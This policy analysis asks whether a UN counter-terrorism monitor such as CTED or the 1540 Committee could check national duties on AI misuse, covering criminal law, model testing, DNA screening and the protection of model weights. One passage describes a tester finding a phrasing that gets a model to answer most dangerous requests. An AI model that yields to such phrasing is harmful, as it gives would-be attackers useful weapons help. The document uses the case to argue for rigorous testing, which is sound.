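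The verifier would need a legal basis that CTED lacks, and a treaty could provide it. CTED needs a state's consent for each visit. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention consented to inspections when they joined, and any member can request a short-notice inspection of another, which the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member has ever made such a request. The convention's routine inspections of declared chemical plants are the better precedent for AI because they take inspectors into private companies.

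The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also supports an international framework. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They argue that a technology that crosses borders so easily is hard to constrain with national rules, and that no country can avoid its effects. The contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. People at some leading Chinese companies were therefore willing to put their names to a study that calls for global rules, though this doesn't mean the companies would admit inspectors.

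The framework would centre on the UN, though not necessarily on the Security Council. The study points to bodies that the General Assembly has set up, including a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance, and to China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The panel and the dialogue can inform governments, but they have no inspectors. The study also covers much more than weapons. It charts a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, more than 60 per cent of which concern issues such as digital security, privacy and transparency. Negotiating a single treaty to cover all of these issues would take a very long time.

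Even a narrow treaty might fail. States tried for years to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Biological weapons are also the field in which an AI treaty would most need to succeed. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and an agreement on AI models without the United States or China would miss most of the leading AI companies. The Security Council can quickly bind all UN member states if no permanent member objects.

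The claim that the decisive controls lie with developers is also too broad. It holds for two of the test-case duties, testing models and protecting weights. The other two depend on legislatures and prosecutors, who define crimes and bring charges, and on DNA firms, which operate in many countries that have no advanced AI developer. Open-weight models weaken the claim further, because once a company has released one, the remaining defences are those that governments and DNA firms maintain.

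Governments matter even for the duties that fall on developers. International inspectors cannot normally enter a private data centre unless national law admits them and requires the company to answer them. Somebody would have to check that each country had passed and applied such a law, and CTED already knows how to do that kind of checking.

Those who favour technical verification can accept all this and still keep most of their case. They could leave the criminal law and DNA screening to a 1540-style committee and send technical inspectors only to the few companies with the most capable models. Resolution 1540 similarly leaves nuclear and chemical verification to the specialised agencies. On this version, "neither" means "neither alone", which is much easier to defend.

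The Council could in principle order such inspections itself. Heupel mentions that it authorised experts from the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee the dismantling of Iraq's weapons programmes. But Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto in the Council.

### Should the Council be making this law at all?

Several legal scholars would object to the Council imposing duties on AI misuse, however those duties were monitored. They wrote about terrorism and weapons, but their concern is the Council's power to make law, so it applies to AI with little adjustment.

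Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that the Council began imposing general duties on states in 2001, with resolution 1373. In the 1990s it had run territories, set up war crimes tribunals and drawn borders, but each task concerned a particular conflict.

McKeever (2021), who worked as a UN legal officer but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Revisiting Security Council action on terrorism* that making counter-terrorism law in this way should be the exception. McKeever finds that the Council made rather little new law in the years after 9/11, then far more once the Islamic State group emerged in 2014. By 2019 it had adopted seven more terrorism resolutions under Chapter VII and nine others, two of them with over 100 paragraphs. McKeever doubts that all this was necessary or that it worked.

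One of McKeever's examples shows what could happen with AI standards. In 2014 the Council called on states to require airlines to send them passenger data before a flight arrived. By 2017 it was making this mandatory, although it acknowledged that many members of the International Civil Aviation Organisation had not yet adopted that body's own standard. The aviation treaty normally lets a country opt out of a standard it finds impracticable by notifying the organisation, but the Council removed that option. The Council could likewise make today's voluntary codes for testing AI models binding, even on countries that had no part in writing them.

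The complaint is partly about consent. During the debate over resolution 1540, India told the Council that it could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. *A Quest for Legitimacy* (Ahrnens, 2007) introduces the dispute with a 2006 remark by Brazil's representative that the Council's "legislative activity" on terrorism "concerns us all". It examines the two resolutions for legality, justifiability, consent and efficiency, and argues that powerful states can use international law only as long as others see it as more than an instrument of power. An AI resolution would be vulnerable to the charge that it was such an instrument, because two permanent members host most of the leading developers and could write duties that suited them but burdened other states.

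These objections are serious, but they don't rule out all new Council legislation. McKeever wants Council lawmaking to be exceptional, which still allows some of it. He quotes José Alvarez's 1996 advice that the Council "could benefit from a measure of normative restraint", which is also compatible with an occasional new rule. A short resolution on AI and weapons of mass destruction, a field where the Council has already legislated, would be a more plausible exception than a general code for AI.

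The objections also concern who makes the duties, which is a separate question from how to monitor them. If governments agreed to the same four duties in a treaty, the complaint about consent would largely disappear, but they would still have to choose between close assessment, lighter monitoring and technical inspection. A treaty could copy CTED's survey and visits.

Heupel gives a practical reason to expect restraint even if nobody argues for it. In Heupel's judgement, the Council could adopt resolutions as intrusive as 1373 and 1540 only because the United States sponsored them and each followed a shock. The first followed 9/11, and the second followed the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. AI duties had no American sponsor in late 2026. They might get one after a disaster or a narrow escape, and the Council would then probably draft them in a hurry,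 using whatever monitoring model was available.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether assessment changes what governments do. If governments fix faults because CTED has found them, close assessment may be worth the cost and intrusion. If they act mainly when aid arrives, or would have acted anyway, the 1540 Committee's lighter methods could achieve much the same with less of both. The question matters less to people who favour technical verification, at least for testing and protecting model weights, because they think a developer can make mistakes even when its government behaves well.

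The views also differ on whether visitors could see what matters in AI. CTED's teams can walk through an airport and watch officers check passports. A team at an AI company might see an office, some slides and a locked server room. If a capable team with the right access could learn a lot from such a visit, the first view is stronger. If only specialists with direct access to the models could, the third is stronger. If no outsider could learn much without also learning dangerous secrets, the 1540 approach may be the best available, even though it relies on what governments choose to report.

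Close assessment would suffer most if the Council obstructed the monitors, because it needs staff, money, access and a committee willing to adopt critical reports, and members can withhold any of these. The 1540 approach needs less from members, but a single member has still been able to hold up that committee's programme of work. A treaty body could have its own budget and voting rules, but it would be of little use for testing models or protecting weights unless the United States and China joined.

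## Do assessments change what states do?

CTED's assessments probably do change what states do sometimes, but nobody has measured how often. Most states have passed at least some of the laws that resolution 1373 requires, and in a few countries one can trace a measure that officials use back to a CTED recommendation. But neither the UN nor its outside reviewers appear to have published the share of recommendations that states carry out, and no statistical study seems to have isolated the effect of CTED's visits. The case for copying CTED therefore depends on examples, interviews and the judgement of CTED's own staff. There is even less evidence that the 1540 Committee's work has changed what states do.

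### Laws passed and laws used

The broadest evidence is in the 2021 global survey. CTED's experts wrote it from their professional judgement, drawing on what states had told the committee, reports from visits to 117 states, workshops, and information from other organisations. The experts worked in the system whose results they were describing, but they included many disappointing results.

By January 2021, 168 states had ratified more than ten of the 19 international counter-terrorism treaties. That was 3.7 per cent more than in the previous survey, from 2016, which works out at about six states. Progress in national law and practice was uneven:

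| Duty | Progress by 2021 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make terrorist financing a crime | Almost all states had done so | Convictions were few, even where the risk was high |
| Freeze suspects' assets | Many states had made significant progress | A large majority appeared never to have used their own power to list suspects |
| Screen air passengers | 86 states received passengers' details in advance, and 53 could use booking records | Many states lacked money, training or data protection laws |
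| Punish people who help foreign fighters travel | States had sped up reviews of their criminal laws | Most of the states CTED had assessed did not make this help a crime |
| Keep weapons from terrorists | 119 states had joined a treaty on illicit firearms, 18 more than in the previous survey | Few states had adequate laws |

States made much more progress in writing laws against terrorist financing than in using them. A freezing mechanism lets a government name a suspected terrorist and order banks to block that person's funds. A lack of suspects may explain why some governments have never used theirs, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since CTED found few convictions for terrorist financing even in high-risk countries. CTED noted that prosecutors often had trouble using financial intelligence in court and charged suspects with other offences instead.

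The survey also provides a rough test of what makes states legislate. In 2001, resolution 1373 required states to criminalise terrorist financing and to stop the supply of weapons to terrorists, and CTED assesses both duties. Twenty years later, nearly every state had a law on financing, but few had adequate laws on weapons. If CTED's assessments were the main cause of new legislation, that gap would probably be smaller.

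A likely reason for the difference is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It evaluates countries and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses, which can make foreign banks wary of doing business there. Arms control has no equivalent list. But weapons laws may also be harder to pass because they affect manufacturers and gun owners, so the comparison doesn't prove that FATF caused the difference. CTED credits recent changes to financing laws jointly to the Council's resolutions, the recommendations from its own visits and FATF's evaluations, without saying how much each contributed.

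No organization currently publishes a list of countries with weak AI controls that banks or investors would act on, so a CTED-style monitor working alone might get results closer to those on weapons than to those on financing.

### From a recommendation to a result

Single cases can show more than global totals because they can show who did what and when. Tunisia is the best documented case. The UN Security Council's *Report to the Counter-Terrorism Committee on the activities and achievements* (2020), which is CTED's account of its work in 2018 and 2019, covers it.

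The CTC's 2015 visit report on Tunisia included a recommendation about freezing terrorists' assets. Tunisia then asked CTED for advice on setting up a freezing mechanism and making it work. CTED brought in UNOCT, which organised expert consultations between January 2017 and July 2018. In November 2018, Tunisia issued its first domestic list of terrorists. It had therefore used its mechanism, which the large majority of states apparently had not done by 2021.

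The visit very probably helped, since Tunisia's request followed from the recommendation. But the government also had reason enough to go after terrorists' money because gunmen had killed dozens of people at a museum in Tunis and a beach resort in Sousse in 2015. Tunisia was also on FATF's list until October 2019. CTED fairly presents the removal as partly a result of the work on asset freezing, but Tunisia surely did that work partly to get off the list. Tunisia might well have ignored the recommendation without FATF, or taken longer to satisfy FATF without CTED's help.

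In CTED's other examples, the trail usually stops earlier:

- In Djibouti, CTED's assessment led to a two-year programme on forensics and border control, which the University of New Haven began in July 2019. A UN trust fund provided $2 million after CTED submitted a proposal.
- In Niger, UNODC helped a specialised judicial unit plan how to deal with its backlog of terrorism cases, and the International Organization for Migration started building border posts.
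- In Iraq, UNOCT developed five projects to meet needs that CTED and the government had identified after a visit in 2015. It did so after high-level consultations in March 2018, so Iraq waited more than two years.

These are real effects, but mostly on aid agencies. CTC recommendations seem to help agencies decide what to fund and governments decide what to ask for. The report does not show whether Niger's courts then tried people sooner or Djibouti's border guards caught more forged passports.

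The other direct evidence comes from governments that told the CTC what they had done. The Council provided for such briefings in resolution 2395 of December 2017, and the first took place two years later. Fink, the former CTED official, writes in Global Observatory that CTED's impact has been easier to identify when states reported back voluntarily, and she names Switzerland, Greece, the Philippines, South Africa, Qatar and the Maldives. The weakness, she notes, is that a state can choose which recommendations to discuss. A government with 72 recommendations could appear cooperative by describing only the ten it had followed.

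States that report back are also a minority. The UN Security Council report lists 31 countries that CTED visited in 2018 and 2019. They include five of Fink's six, along with Finland and Indonesia, which have also briefed the committee, so seven of the 31 are known to have reported back. The true figure is higher, since Fink was giving examples and some other governments sent written replies that the committee has not published. Even so, the states whose accounts are known are probably among the more willing ones.

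The same list includes the United States, which CTED visited for a week in April and May 2019, and China, which it visited that autumn. Both were "focused" visits on selected topics. They are an encouraging precedent for monitoring AI duties, since the two countries with most of the leading AI developers have at times let UN assessors in. But neither country is among Fink's examples, and neither appears to have published its visit report. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether a visit has ever changed anything in such a powerful country.

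### The missing count and the unpublished review

CTED keeps good records of its own work. The United Nations' *New Report*, a summary of CTED's activities from 2018 to 2021, lists 46 visits, some of them partly virtual, and desk reviews of all 193 member states. CTED also referred 705 high-priority needs for technical help in 42 recently visited countries to other UN bodies, or about 17 per country. The summary doesn't report how many of those needs were later met.

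It should be feasible to count how many recommendations states carry out. The UAE Mission to the UN has described CTED and UNOCT working together to update a database of recommendations and make it more useful. If someone recorded for each entry whether the state had carried it out fully, partly or not at all, and on what evidence, CTED could publish an overall percentage without naming any country. The figure would need careful reading because governments tend to do the easy things first. A state that had joined two treaties and held a workshop might score better than one that had spent three years rewriting its criminal code. Separate figures for priority recommendations would help.

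In Resolution 2617, adopted on 30 December 2021, the Security Council told CTED to make recommendations about its own mandate based on the "effectiveness, timeliness and impact" of its visits, assessments and recommendations. According to The Diplomatic Insight's *Security Council extends mandate of CTED*, CTED had six months to do this, until mid-2022. In November 2025 Fink wrote that the review was still unavailable to the wider UN membership, the UN's partners and the public. It does not appear to have come out since.

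Some secrecy would be understandable if the review discussed how particular governments had responded. But that would not explain withholding the whole document, because a description of the method and a few totals would not embarrass anyone. Members of the CTC may know what the review found, but everyone else is asked to take the system's value on trust, including the roughly 180 governments that are outside the Council at any one time and have to answer its questions.

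The Council renewed CTED's mandate anyway. On 27 October 2025, the CTC marked CTED's twentieth anniversary with an open briefing, half of which was about CTED's impact, according to Security Council Report. The briefing was not an evaluation, though the anniversary would have been a natural time to release one. In the negotiations that December, members apparently agreed from the outset to leave CTED's tasks unchanged, according to Security Council Report. This suggests that most members are content with CTED, but governments can value it for reasons other than its effect on compliance, such as the information it gives them about other countries.

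### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers have mostly had to rely on asking people for their views. *Continuity Amid Change* (Bonnefont, Sarfati and Ipe, 2021) reports on the largest consultation specifically about CTED's mandate among the reviews discussed here. The Global Center on Cooperative Security and the International Peace Institute ran it before the 2021 renewal, with funding from Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland. They used a survey, interviews, three focus groups and two workshops. Participants included members of the CTC, other governments, UN staff and civil society groups.

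Most participants valued CTED's assessments as technical work. Government representatives said that the visits and follow-up had brought their national counter-terrorism agencies together and kept them talking. Bonnefont and colleagues concluded that there is "no objective evaluative data" to support many participants' assumption that the Council's counter-terrorism work, including CTED's, had improved compliance over the years. They added that critics blamed the Council's efforts for exaggerating the terrorist threat and damaging human rights.

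The paper rightly separates what participants assumed from what anyone could demonstrate, but its method is limited. It reports that "many" or "some" participants held a view and gives no totals, so a reader can't tell whether "some" means three people or thirty.

They recommended that the CTC and CTED track what states do about each recommendation, and that CTED regularly collect data on whether its assessments influence aid projects. They also suggested adding a rating system or a "whitelist" of compliant states to CTED's electronic survey. A whitelist would slightly resemble FATF's method, since a state left off it would face pressure to explain why. It would also end the practice of never shaming states, and governments might be less frank with assessors who would be grading them.

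The Securing the Future Initiative consulted more people on a broader subject, the Council's approach to counter-terrorism. Over 500 representatives of governments, international organisations, universities and civil society took part in the review. According to Fink's summary in Global Observatory, it found that policies were often disconnected from local conditions and that regional priorities were sidelined, particularly in Africa. States that wanted to deal with terrorism but lacked the means were asked to do too much with too little support.

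If that last criticism is right, a low rate of carrying out recommendations would not necessarily mean that CTED had assessed badly. A small justice ministry might agree with every recommendation in a visit report but have only two lawyers to carry them out. More visits would then mostly add recommendations, and the money might do more good paying for another lawyer. A consultation can't establish how common this is, however many people take part, because they are not a random sample.

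Rosand, Millar and Chowdhury Fink (2022) also relied on surveys and interviews, together with desk research and their own experience in the field. Many of their interviews were off the record, which lets diplomats and officials speak more freely but means nobody else can check what they said.

The reviewers are not fully independent of CTED or of one another. Fink co-wrote the 2022 report, wrote the 2025 article, and has advised the International Peace Institute, which helped to produce the 2021 brief. She and Sarfati both used to work at CTED. These ties would be a serious problem if the reviewers were reporting great success. But they say the evidence is missing, which is more believable coming from people with long careers in and around the system, because they have little reason to play down its achievements.

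### The 1540 Committee's record

The 1540 Committee publishes more about individual countries, but its main figures measure participation. By November 2022, 185 states had sent it at least one report, and 157 had named a national contact point, an official the committee can write to. Thirty-eight states had also submitted a total of 46 voluntary action plans.

Fewer states complete the harder steps, as one would expect in a mostly voluntary system. There are more plans than states with plans, so some governments must have written more than one, which is mildly encouraging. But a state can take all of these steps without securing any dangerous material, such as anthrax.

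Changes in the matrices over time look like a better measure, because they concern actual laws. If a country had 40 X's in one version and 60 in the next, it would be natural to conclude that it had adopted 20 new measures. That could easily be wrong, since an X can appear in several ways:

- The state has passed a new law.
- The experts have found an old law that they missed last time.
- The committee has changed the form.
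- The experts have cited one broad law in several more rows, as they did with Georgia's public health law.

The United Kingdom's plan to redo its matrix from scratch shows why it is hard to tell whether assessments change what states do. If the new version contains more X's, that may be because officials from several departments searched more thoroughly, not because the country changed what it does.

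Even a new law may have nothing to do with resolution 1540. The environmental law in Bhutan's matrix came three years after the resolution, but the obvious purpose of such a law is to protect the environment. The American rules on dangerous pathogens date from the 1990s, so the resolution cannot have prompted their introduction.

A fairer test would use the same version of the form for both dates, count only laws adopted between them, and ask officials or search parliamentary records to find out why the government proposed those laws. This would be laborious for 193 countries but manageable for twenty. The 2027 comprehensive review would be a good occasion to try it, but the committee can't agree to judge states' compliance and may also not want to assess how much it affects that compliance.

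### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing the laws of countries CTED has visited with those of countries it has not would show very little about the effect of its visits, because the two groups were different to begin with.

A government that consents to a visit may already be planning reforms, or may want to show off a system it is proud of. Such a country would tend to do well afterwards even if the visit achieved nothing, so comparing visited states with unvisited ones would overstate CTED's effect.

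The CTC's choice of countries creates the opposite bias, because it takes risk into account. By the end of 2018, CTED had visited Niger five times, Mali four times and Burkina Faso three times, and terrorism was spreading in all three. Someone who simply plotted visits against attacks might wrongly conclude that the visits caused the attacks. There is no reason to think the two biases cancel out.

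Attacks are a poor measure of whether assessments work. CTED assessed Sri Lanka in 2016, and bombers killed 259 people at churches and hotels there at Easter 2019. The bombings don't show that the recommendations were bad or that the government ignored them. A country can also follow every recommendation and suffer no attacks only because no terrorist group was interested in it.

Comparing CTED with the 1540 Committee is harder still. Many governments face terrorism at home and would want laws against it whatever the Council said, while far fewer have nuclear material or a large chemical industry to worry about. If states had passed more laws under resolution 1373 than under 1540, the resolutions' subject matter might explain the difference better than CTED's monitoring. A ban on financing terrorism can also help a state meet both resolutions, so each committee could claim credit for the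 same law.

Visits are meant to improve how well controls work in practice. A study that counted statutes would not measure this, because a state can pass a law without having a working control.

Timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of a visit from that of the duty. Resolution 1373 has bound every state since 2001, but CTED's visits began only in 2005, so one could check whether each country passed its laws before or after its first visit. But a ministry that knows assessors are coming may rush a bill through beforehand, and a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count that law as one the visit did not cause.

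The pandemic made a better comparison possible, because it kept CTED from reaching 31 of the 33 states that the CTC had approved for visits in early 2020. Those states could be compared with the 31 that CTED had visited in the previous two years. The CTC had selected both groups, so they should be more alike than visited and unvisited states in general. This comparison would be much better than what exists now, though still flawed. Some of the waiting states might have refused a visit, some later had virtual or hybrid visits, and the pandemic disrupted parliaments everywhere.

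Only CTED and the CTC could properly study whether assessments change what states do, because the desk assessments that record each state's progress are confidential. They would also need at least two assessments of each state, some years apart. In December 2019, CTED listed only three states, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia, as having started a second round. It has since finished desk assessments of all 193 UN member states, which gives later rounds a baseline.

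A new monitor for AI duties could plan for this from the start. It could assess every state from documents before making any visits, then choose at random which to visit first among those that seemed equally urgent. After two or three years, it could compare the states it had visited with those still waiting. This would cost almost nothing extra and would avoid most of the problems above.

A statistical comparison of states would work for the criminal offence, which every state would have to create, and perhaps for DNA screening, since DNA firms operate in many countries. It would not work for testing AI models or protecting their weights, because too few countries host leading developers. For those duties, the monitor would have to follow individual recommendations, as one can in Tunisia, and ask each time what else might have made the government act.

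## What a visiting team could check about AI controls

A team of UN experts on a five-day visit could learn a good deal about how a country would prosecute someone who used AI to help terrorists, and about how its DNA synthesis firms screen orders. The team could answer most of these questions by reading statutes and records and talking to people. It would learn much less about what an AI model can do or how well a company protects the model's weights, because judging a model or a server takes long hands-on work by people who know how to attack it.

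### What each monitor would find

To check for the criminal offence, the 1540 Committee's experts would look for an article in the penal code. If they found one, they would enter an X in the matrix, probably even if the article was a general ban that did not mention AI.

A CTED-style team would read the wording of a law closely. CTED went through Hungary's terrorism offence phrase by phrase. It objected, for instance, that "takes control of significant material assets" was vague, although the phrase seemed aimed at acts such as hostage-taking. It also noted that Hungary had added an offence of financing terrorism that requires no specific purpose.

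An AI offence raises the same question of purpose. If prosecutors have to prove that the accused wanted an attack to happen, someone who sells a chatbot with its safeguards removed and deliberately avoids asking who is buying may go free. If they don't have to prove any purpose, the law could cover a researcher who, as the testing duty requires, asks a model dangerous questions to find out whether it answers them.

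The CTC encouraged Hungary to keep training judges and investigators in the use of digital evidence. A team asking about AI could use interviews to learn what statutes don't contain, such as how prosecutors would get a suspect's conversations from an AI company abroad. The team could not count offences that nobody noticed. A country may have no prosecutions because it has no such criminals, or because its investigators wouldn't recognise one. Asking the police to talk through an imaginary case would help a little in telling which.

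For DNA orders, a matrix would record whether the law requires screening, which authority enforces it and what penalties that authority can impose. A visiting team could ask how many orders each DNA firm stopped for a closer look. Suppose that last year, three firms of similar size in one country stopped 400, 350 and none. The third firm's software is probably badly set up, or nobody reads its alerts, though its customers may be unusually trustworthy. The team could then visit that firm and watch an employee deal with a flagged order.

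CTED's teams already do something similar at airports. In Hungary they visited Budapest airport and the Röszke border crossing, and they met the company that runs the airport as well as government officials. CTED therefore has experience talking to a business that carries out part of a state's duty, though the Hungarian state owned most of that company. Finding specialists would be harder. CTED borrows aviation experts from ICAO, but there is no equivalent UN agency for synthetic DNA.

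Both monitors would miss some evasion. A customer can split a dangerous sequence among firms in several countries so that each sees only a harmless fragment, and a laboratory with its own DNA synthesizer doesn't need to order from anyone. The best way to check a firm is to place a suspicious order without warning. CTED couldn't do this itself because it arranges its site visits in advance, but it could ask whether the national regulator does and what the latest test found.

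Paperwork on model testing would be misleading, because the matrix would cite a law and an agency without showing whether the tests were any good. A visiting team could ask about the agency's staff and past decisions, but the answers wouldn't show this either.

To judge a test of a model's safeguards, a visiting UN team would need someone who could try to break them, and the developer would have to allow it. Suppose one tester spends a day putting 100 dangerous requests to a model, which refuses 98. Another spends two weeks on the same model and finds a way of phrasing the requests that gets useful answers to 60. A team that read only the first report would have no reason to doubt it, and a diplomat or lawyer could study it closely without seeing what was missing. If the law covered only models on sale, the team might also never hear about a more capable model that the developer used internally.

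This difficulty is worse for the protection of model weights, because a thief might copy them without leaving a trace, and a stock check like a nuclear inspector's would find nothing missing.

A visiting team also has no bulky object to look for. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements for lessons about AI, including the START I treaty. Under that treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors watched some of each other's facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle and container big enough to hold a missile or other item the treaty limited. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be copied in less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

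A matrix could record that the law requires companies to secure their model weights. A visiting team could see guards, locked rooms and a list of people with access, but a thief would probably come through the network or already work at the company. The team could also ask whether the company limits how fast data can leave its servers and whether it has asked outsiders to try to break in. Without technical access, though, the team would have to take the answers on trust.

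### A state with a leading developer, and a state without one

Norland and Tavia are two imagined states. Norland hosts one of the world's leading AI developers and two DNA firms, and has a government office that oversees model testing. Tavia has no AI developer of any size. People there use foreign chatbots, and its main university and a few companies run open-weight models on their own computers.

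Both have the same four duties, but a team that asked each the same questions would waste much of its time.

| Duty | A useful question in Norland | A useful question in Tavia |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal offence | Does the law protect people who test dangerous capabilities as their job? | How would police get a suspect's records from an AI company abroad? |
| Model testing | When did the government receive the test results for each model released last year? | Does anyone adapt open-weight models for work in biology or chemistry? |
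| DNA screening | How many orders did each firm stop, and what happened next? | Who imports synthetic DNA, or machines that make it? |
| Protection of weights | Who can copy the weights, and which official can demand to know? | Does a local data centre hold a foreign developer's private weights? |

Before travelling to Norland, the team asks the testing office when it received the developer's report on each model, and compares those dates with the public release dates.

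| Model | Report reaches the office | Release |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 January | 12 January |
| B | 20 February | 18 February |
| C | 2 April | 3 April |
| D | No report | 10 May |

The office had eight days to consider model A and one day to consider model C. It received model B's results after the public release and never received anything on model D. The team can see from these dates, without testing any model, that the office is not in a position to stop a bad release. It can recommend that Norland require reports a fixed number of days before release, and a year later it can ask for the new dates.

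If the government and the company allow the meeting, the team might then pick model C and follow it through the company. It would ask the testers which version they examined. A careful developer could show matching digital fingerprints for the tested and released files (short codes calculated from a file, which change if the file does). But many safeguards in a commercial AI service, such as filters that block dangerous answers, run outside the model file, so the company could weaken them the next day without changing the fingerprint.

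The team should also ask whether the developer's employees can report a problem to the government without losing their jobs. Wasil and colleagues describe two weapons programmes that were discovered through tips rather than routine checks. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons work, which the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of detecting. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear activities in 2002, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency had the right to carry out inspections. If a developer misled its own government about a test, an employee would be far more likely than a visitor to know.

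Questions like these would not help in Tavia, where a visiting team would find no test reports to examine and no leading company to visit. The government could reasonably ask to have the testing duty marked as not applicable, provided that it had checked for Tavian models that ought to be tested. A Tavian firm might have made one by further training an open-weight model on laboratory data, and a ministry that believed Tavia "has no AI industry" would not know.

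Walking through a single case would be more useful than most of a questionnaire. Suppose a student downloads a model, runs it on a laptop and uses it to plan the production of a toxin. No AI company sees the conversation, so none can report it or hand over records. The first warning comes when a chemical supplier thinks the student's order looks odd. The team asks the police, the health ministry and the university whom the supplier should call. If their answers differ, or they have none, the team has found a fault that Tavia can fix within weeks at little cost.

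The police would also need to know how to examine the laptop, and the university would need to know who can use its laboratories. In a country like Tavia, these ordinary policing and laboratory safety measures do more to stop an AI-assisted attack than any rule the country could impose on a developer, because the student's model is already public.

Most countries are much more like Tavia. A survey on AI duties could therefore start by asking who develops, modifies or stores models in the country, so that most governments would only need to fill in a short form. The assessors could spend the time saved on the few countries like Norland, where they would have something new to check with every release.

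### Three months for a report, weeks for a model

Under CTED's current timetable, the committee would receive the full report on Norland about three months after the visit, and Norland would say what it had done about the recommendations roughly ten months after that.

AI developers can release new models faster than that. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google's latest model was its fourth in seven weeks, or about one every twelve days. At that pace, a developer would release about seven more models between the end of the visit and the day the committee received the report. Those seven weeks were unusually busy, and not every release is a big advance. But even a developer that released one model every six weeks would by then have replaced the model the team asked about.

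Open-weight models complicate the comparison further. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If that gap held, the report on how well Norland was guarding the model there would appear at about the same time as an open-weight model that was roughly as capable.

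This calculation is rough, because Raschka's figure comes from general benchmark scores and the gap may be different for the skills that matter in building a weapon. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity. But even seven months is less than the time Norland would have to report back. Guarding one model's weights gives only temporary protection, and a slow monitor could take most of that time to write its report.

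The delay is too long for findings about a particular model or security fault. If the team learned that ordinary office laptops could reach the server holding the weights, a recommendation in June would be nearly useless. CTED's teams do tell the host their main findings on the last day of a visit, so Norland could fix the fault that weekend. The committee gets preliminary findings within two weeks, but it would be slow to find out whether Norland had fixed the fault, which matters if other governments are relying on the monitor to tell them.

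Findings about laws and institutions stay accurate much longer. If a criminal offence does not cover advice, the gap will remain until parliament amends the law. A DNA firm that never checks who its customers are will probably still not be checking next year, and a testing office without a biologist will still be unable to interpret the results of a biology test. A report after three months and a follow-up after a year would be tolerable for these faults, and that is about as fast as most governments can hire staff or change a law.

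The long interval between visits is harder to excuse. According to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *News Articles* (2026), CTED visited North Macedonia from 2 to 6 November 2026 to follow up on visits made in 2006 and 2011. Most of today's AI developers did not exist in 2011. Yet CTED can send out teams in quick succession. The same list shows visits to Lebanon from 12 to 16 October and Bosnia and Herzegovina from 26 to 30 October, which with North Macedonia makes three visits in four weeks.

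### How the CTC has dealt with earlier technologies

An AI monitor would have to keep revising what it looks for, as the CTC has tried to do. In the Delhi Declaration, which it adopted in India in October 2022, the committee promised its guiding principles on new technology. According to Global Issues' *UN Security Council boosts commitment to fight digital terror* (2022), it also promised a collection of good practices for using the same technologies against terrorists. That December the Security Council welcomed the declaration and called on the committee to consider developing the principles "within a reasonable period", according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

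The Counter-Terrorism Committee's guidance on drones took about 14 months, and its guidance on financial technology took about 26. The committee adopted the financial technology guidance on 6 January 2025, according to its *Non-binding guiding principles*. Work on guidance for information and communication technologies, the topic closest to AI, had not begun by the end of November 2025.

There is no public sign that it has begun since. Just Security's *Global Governance of Emerging Technologies*, a sympathetic account published in April 2026, lists only the guidance on drones and payments as having come out of Delhi. The CTC's news from early July to 10 November 2026 covers side events on drones, aviation security and homemade bombs, and a CTED study of terrorist propaganda, but no new principles. The committee could be working on them in private, but it had published none four years after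 promising them.

In its presidential statement of 11 September 2026, the Security Council expressed "particular concern" about terrorists' growing use of the internet and other information and communication technologies, and asked states to cooperate against it (Xinhua, *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks*, 2026). Xinhua's summary mentions no deadline or new guidance.

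The CTC once wrote guidance quickly. The Council created new duties concerning foreign terrorist fighters in September 2014, when the Islamic State group had just overrun large parts of Iraq, and the committee finished its Madrid Guiding Principles on how to carry them out in 2015. Members agreed about the danger and wanted something done. Drones and digital payments were less urgent but still fairly manageable, because most governments already have an aviation authority and a financial regulator that can apply the guidance. Guidance on the internet touches on speech, surveillance and the power of technology companies, about which Council members disagree. That is probably why the committee left it until last, and guidance on AI would raise many of the same disagreements.

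The committee's existing drone guidance is also rather general. Its four principles, as listed by Trends MENA, are that states should bring drones into their counter-terrorism strategies and laws, improve their understanding of the threat, develop ways to detect and respond to drones, and build capacity and exchange information. Most of this would still be sensible advice if "AI models" replaced "drones", but an assessor couldn't use it to judge whether a company's biology test was adequate.

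Work also remains after guidance is published. The United Arab Emirates chaired the committee when it produced the drone principles. More recently, the UAE Mission to the UN cited attacks on the country's Barakah nuclear power plant and urged governments to turn existing guidance into practical capabilities. In August 2026, CTED was still working with countries to keep drones away from non-state actors, according to UN Press' *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da’esh’s Expansive, Adaptive Network* (2026).

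The Just Security article defends this kind of guidance because it can fill a gap while the technology is still changing and governments cannot yet agree on firmer rules. But the article also says that terrorists often adapt to new rules within weeks, which weakens the case for guidance that takes two years. It also quotes the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, who complained that bodies often draft such guidelines "in processes that are non-transparent". For AI, that would mean a committee of fifteen governments deciding in private what a good safety test is, and companies in other countries finding out afterwards.

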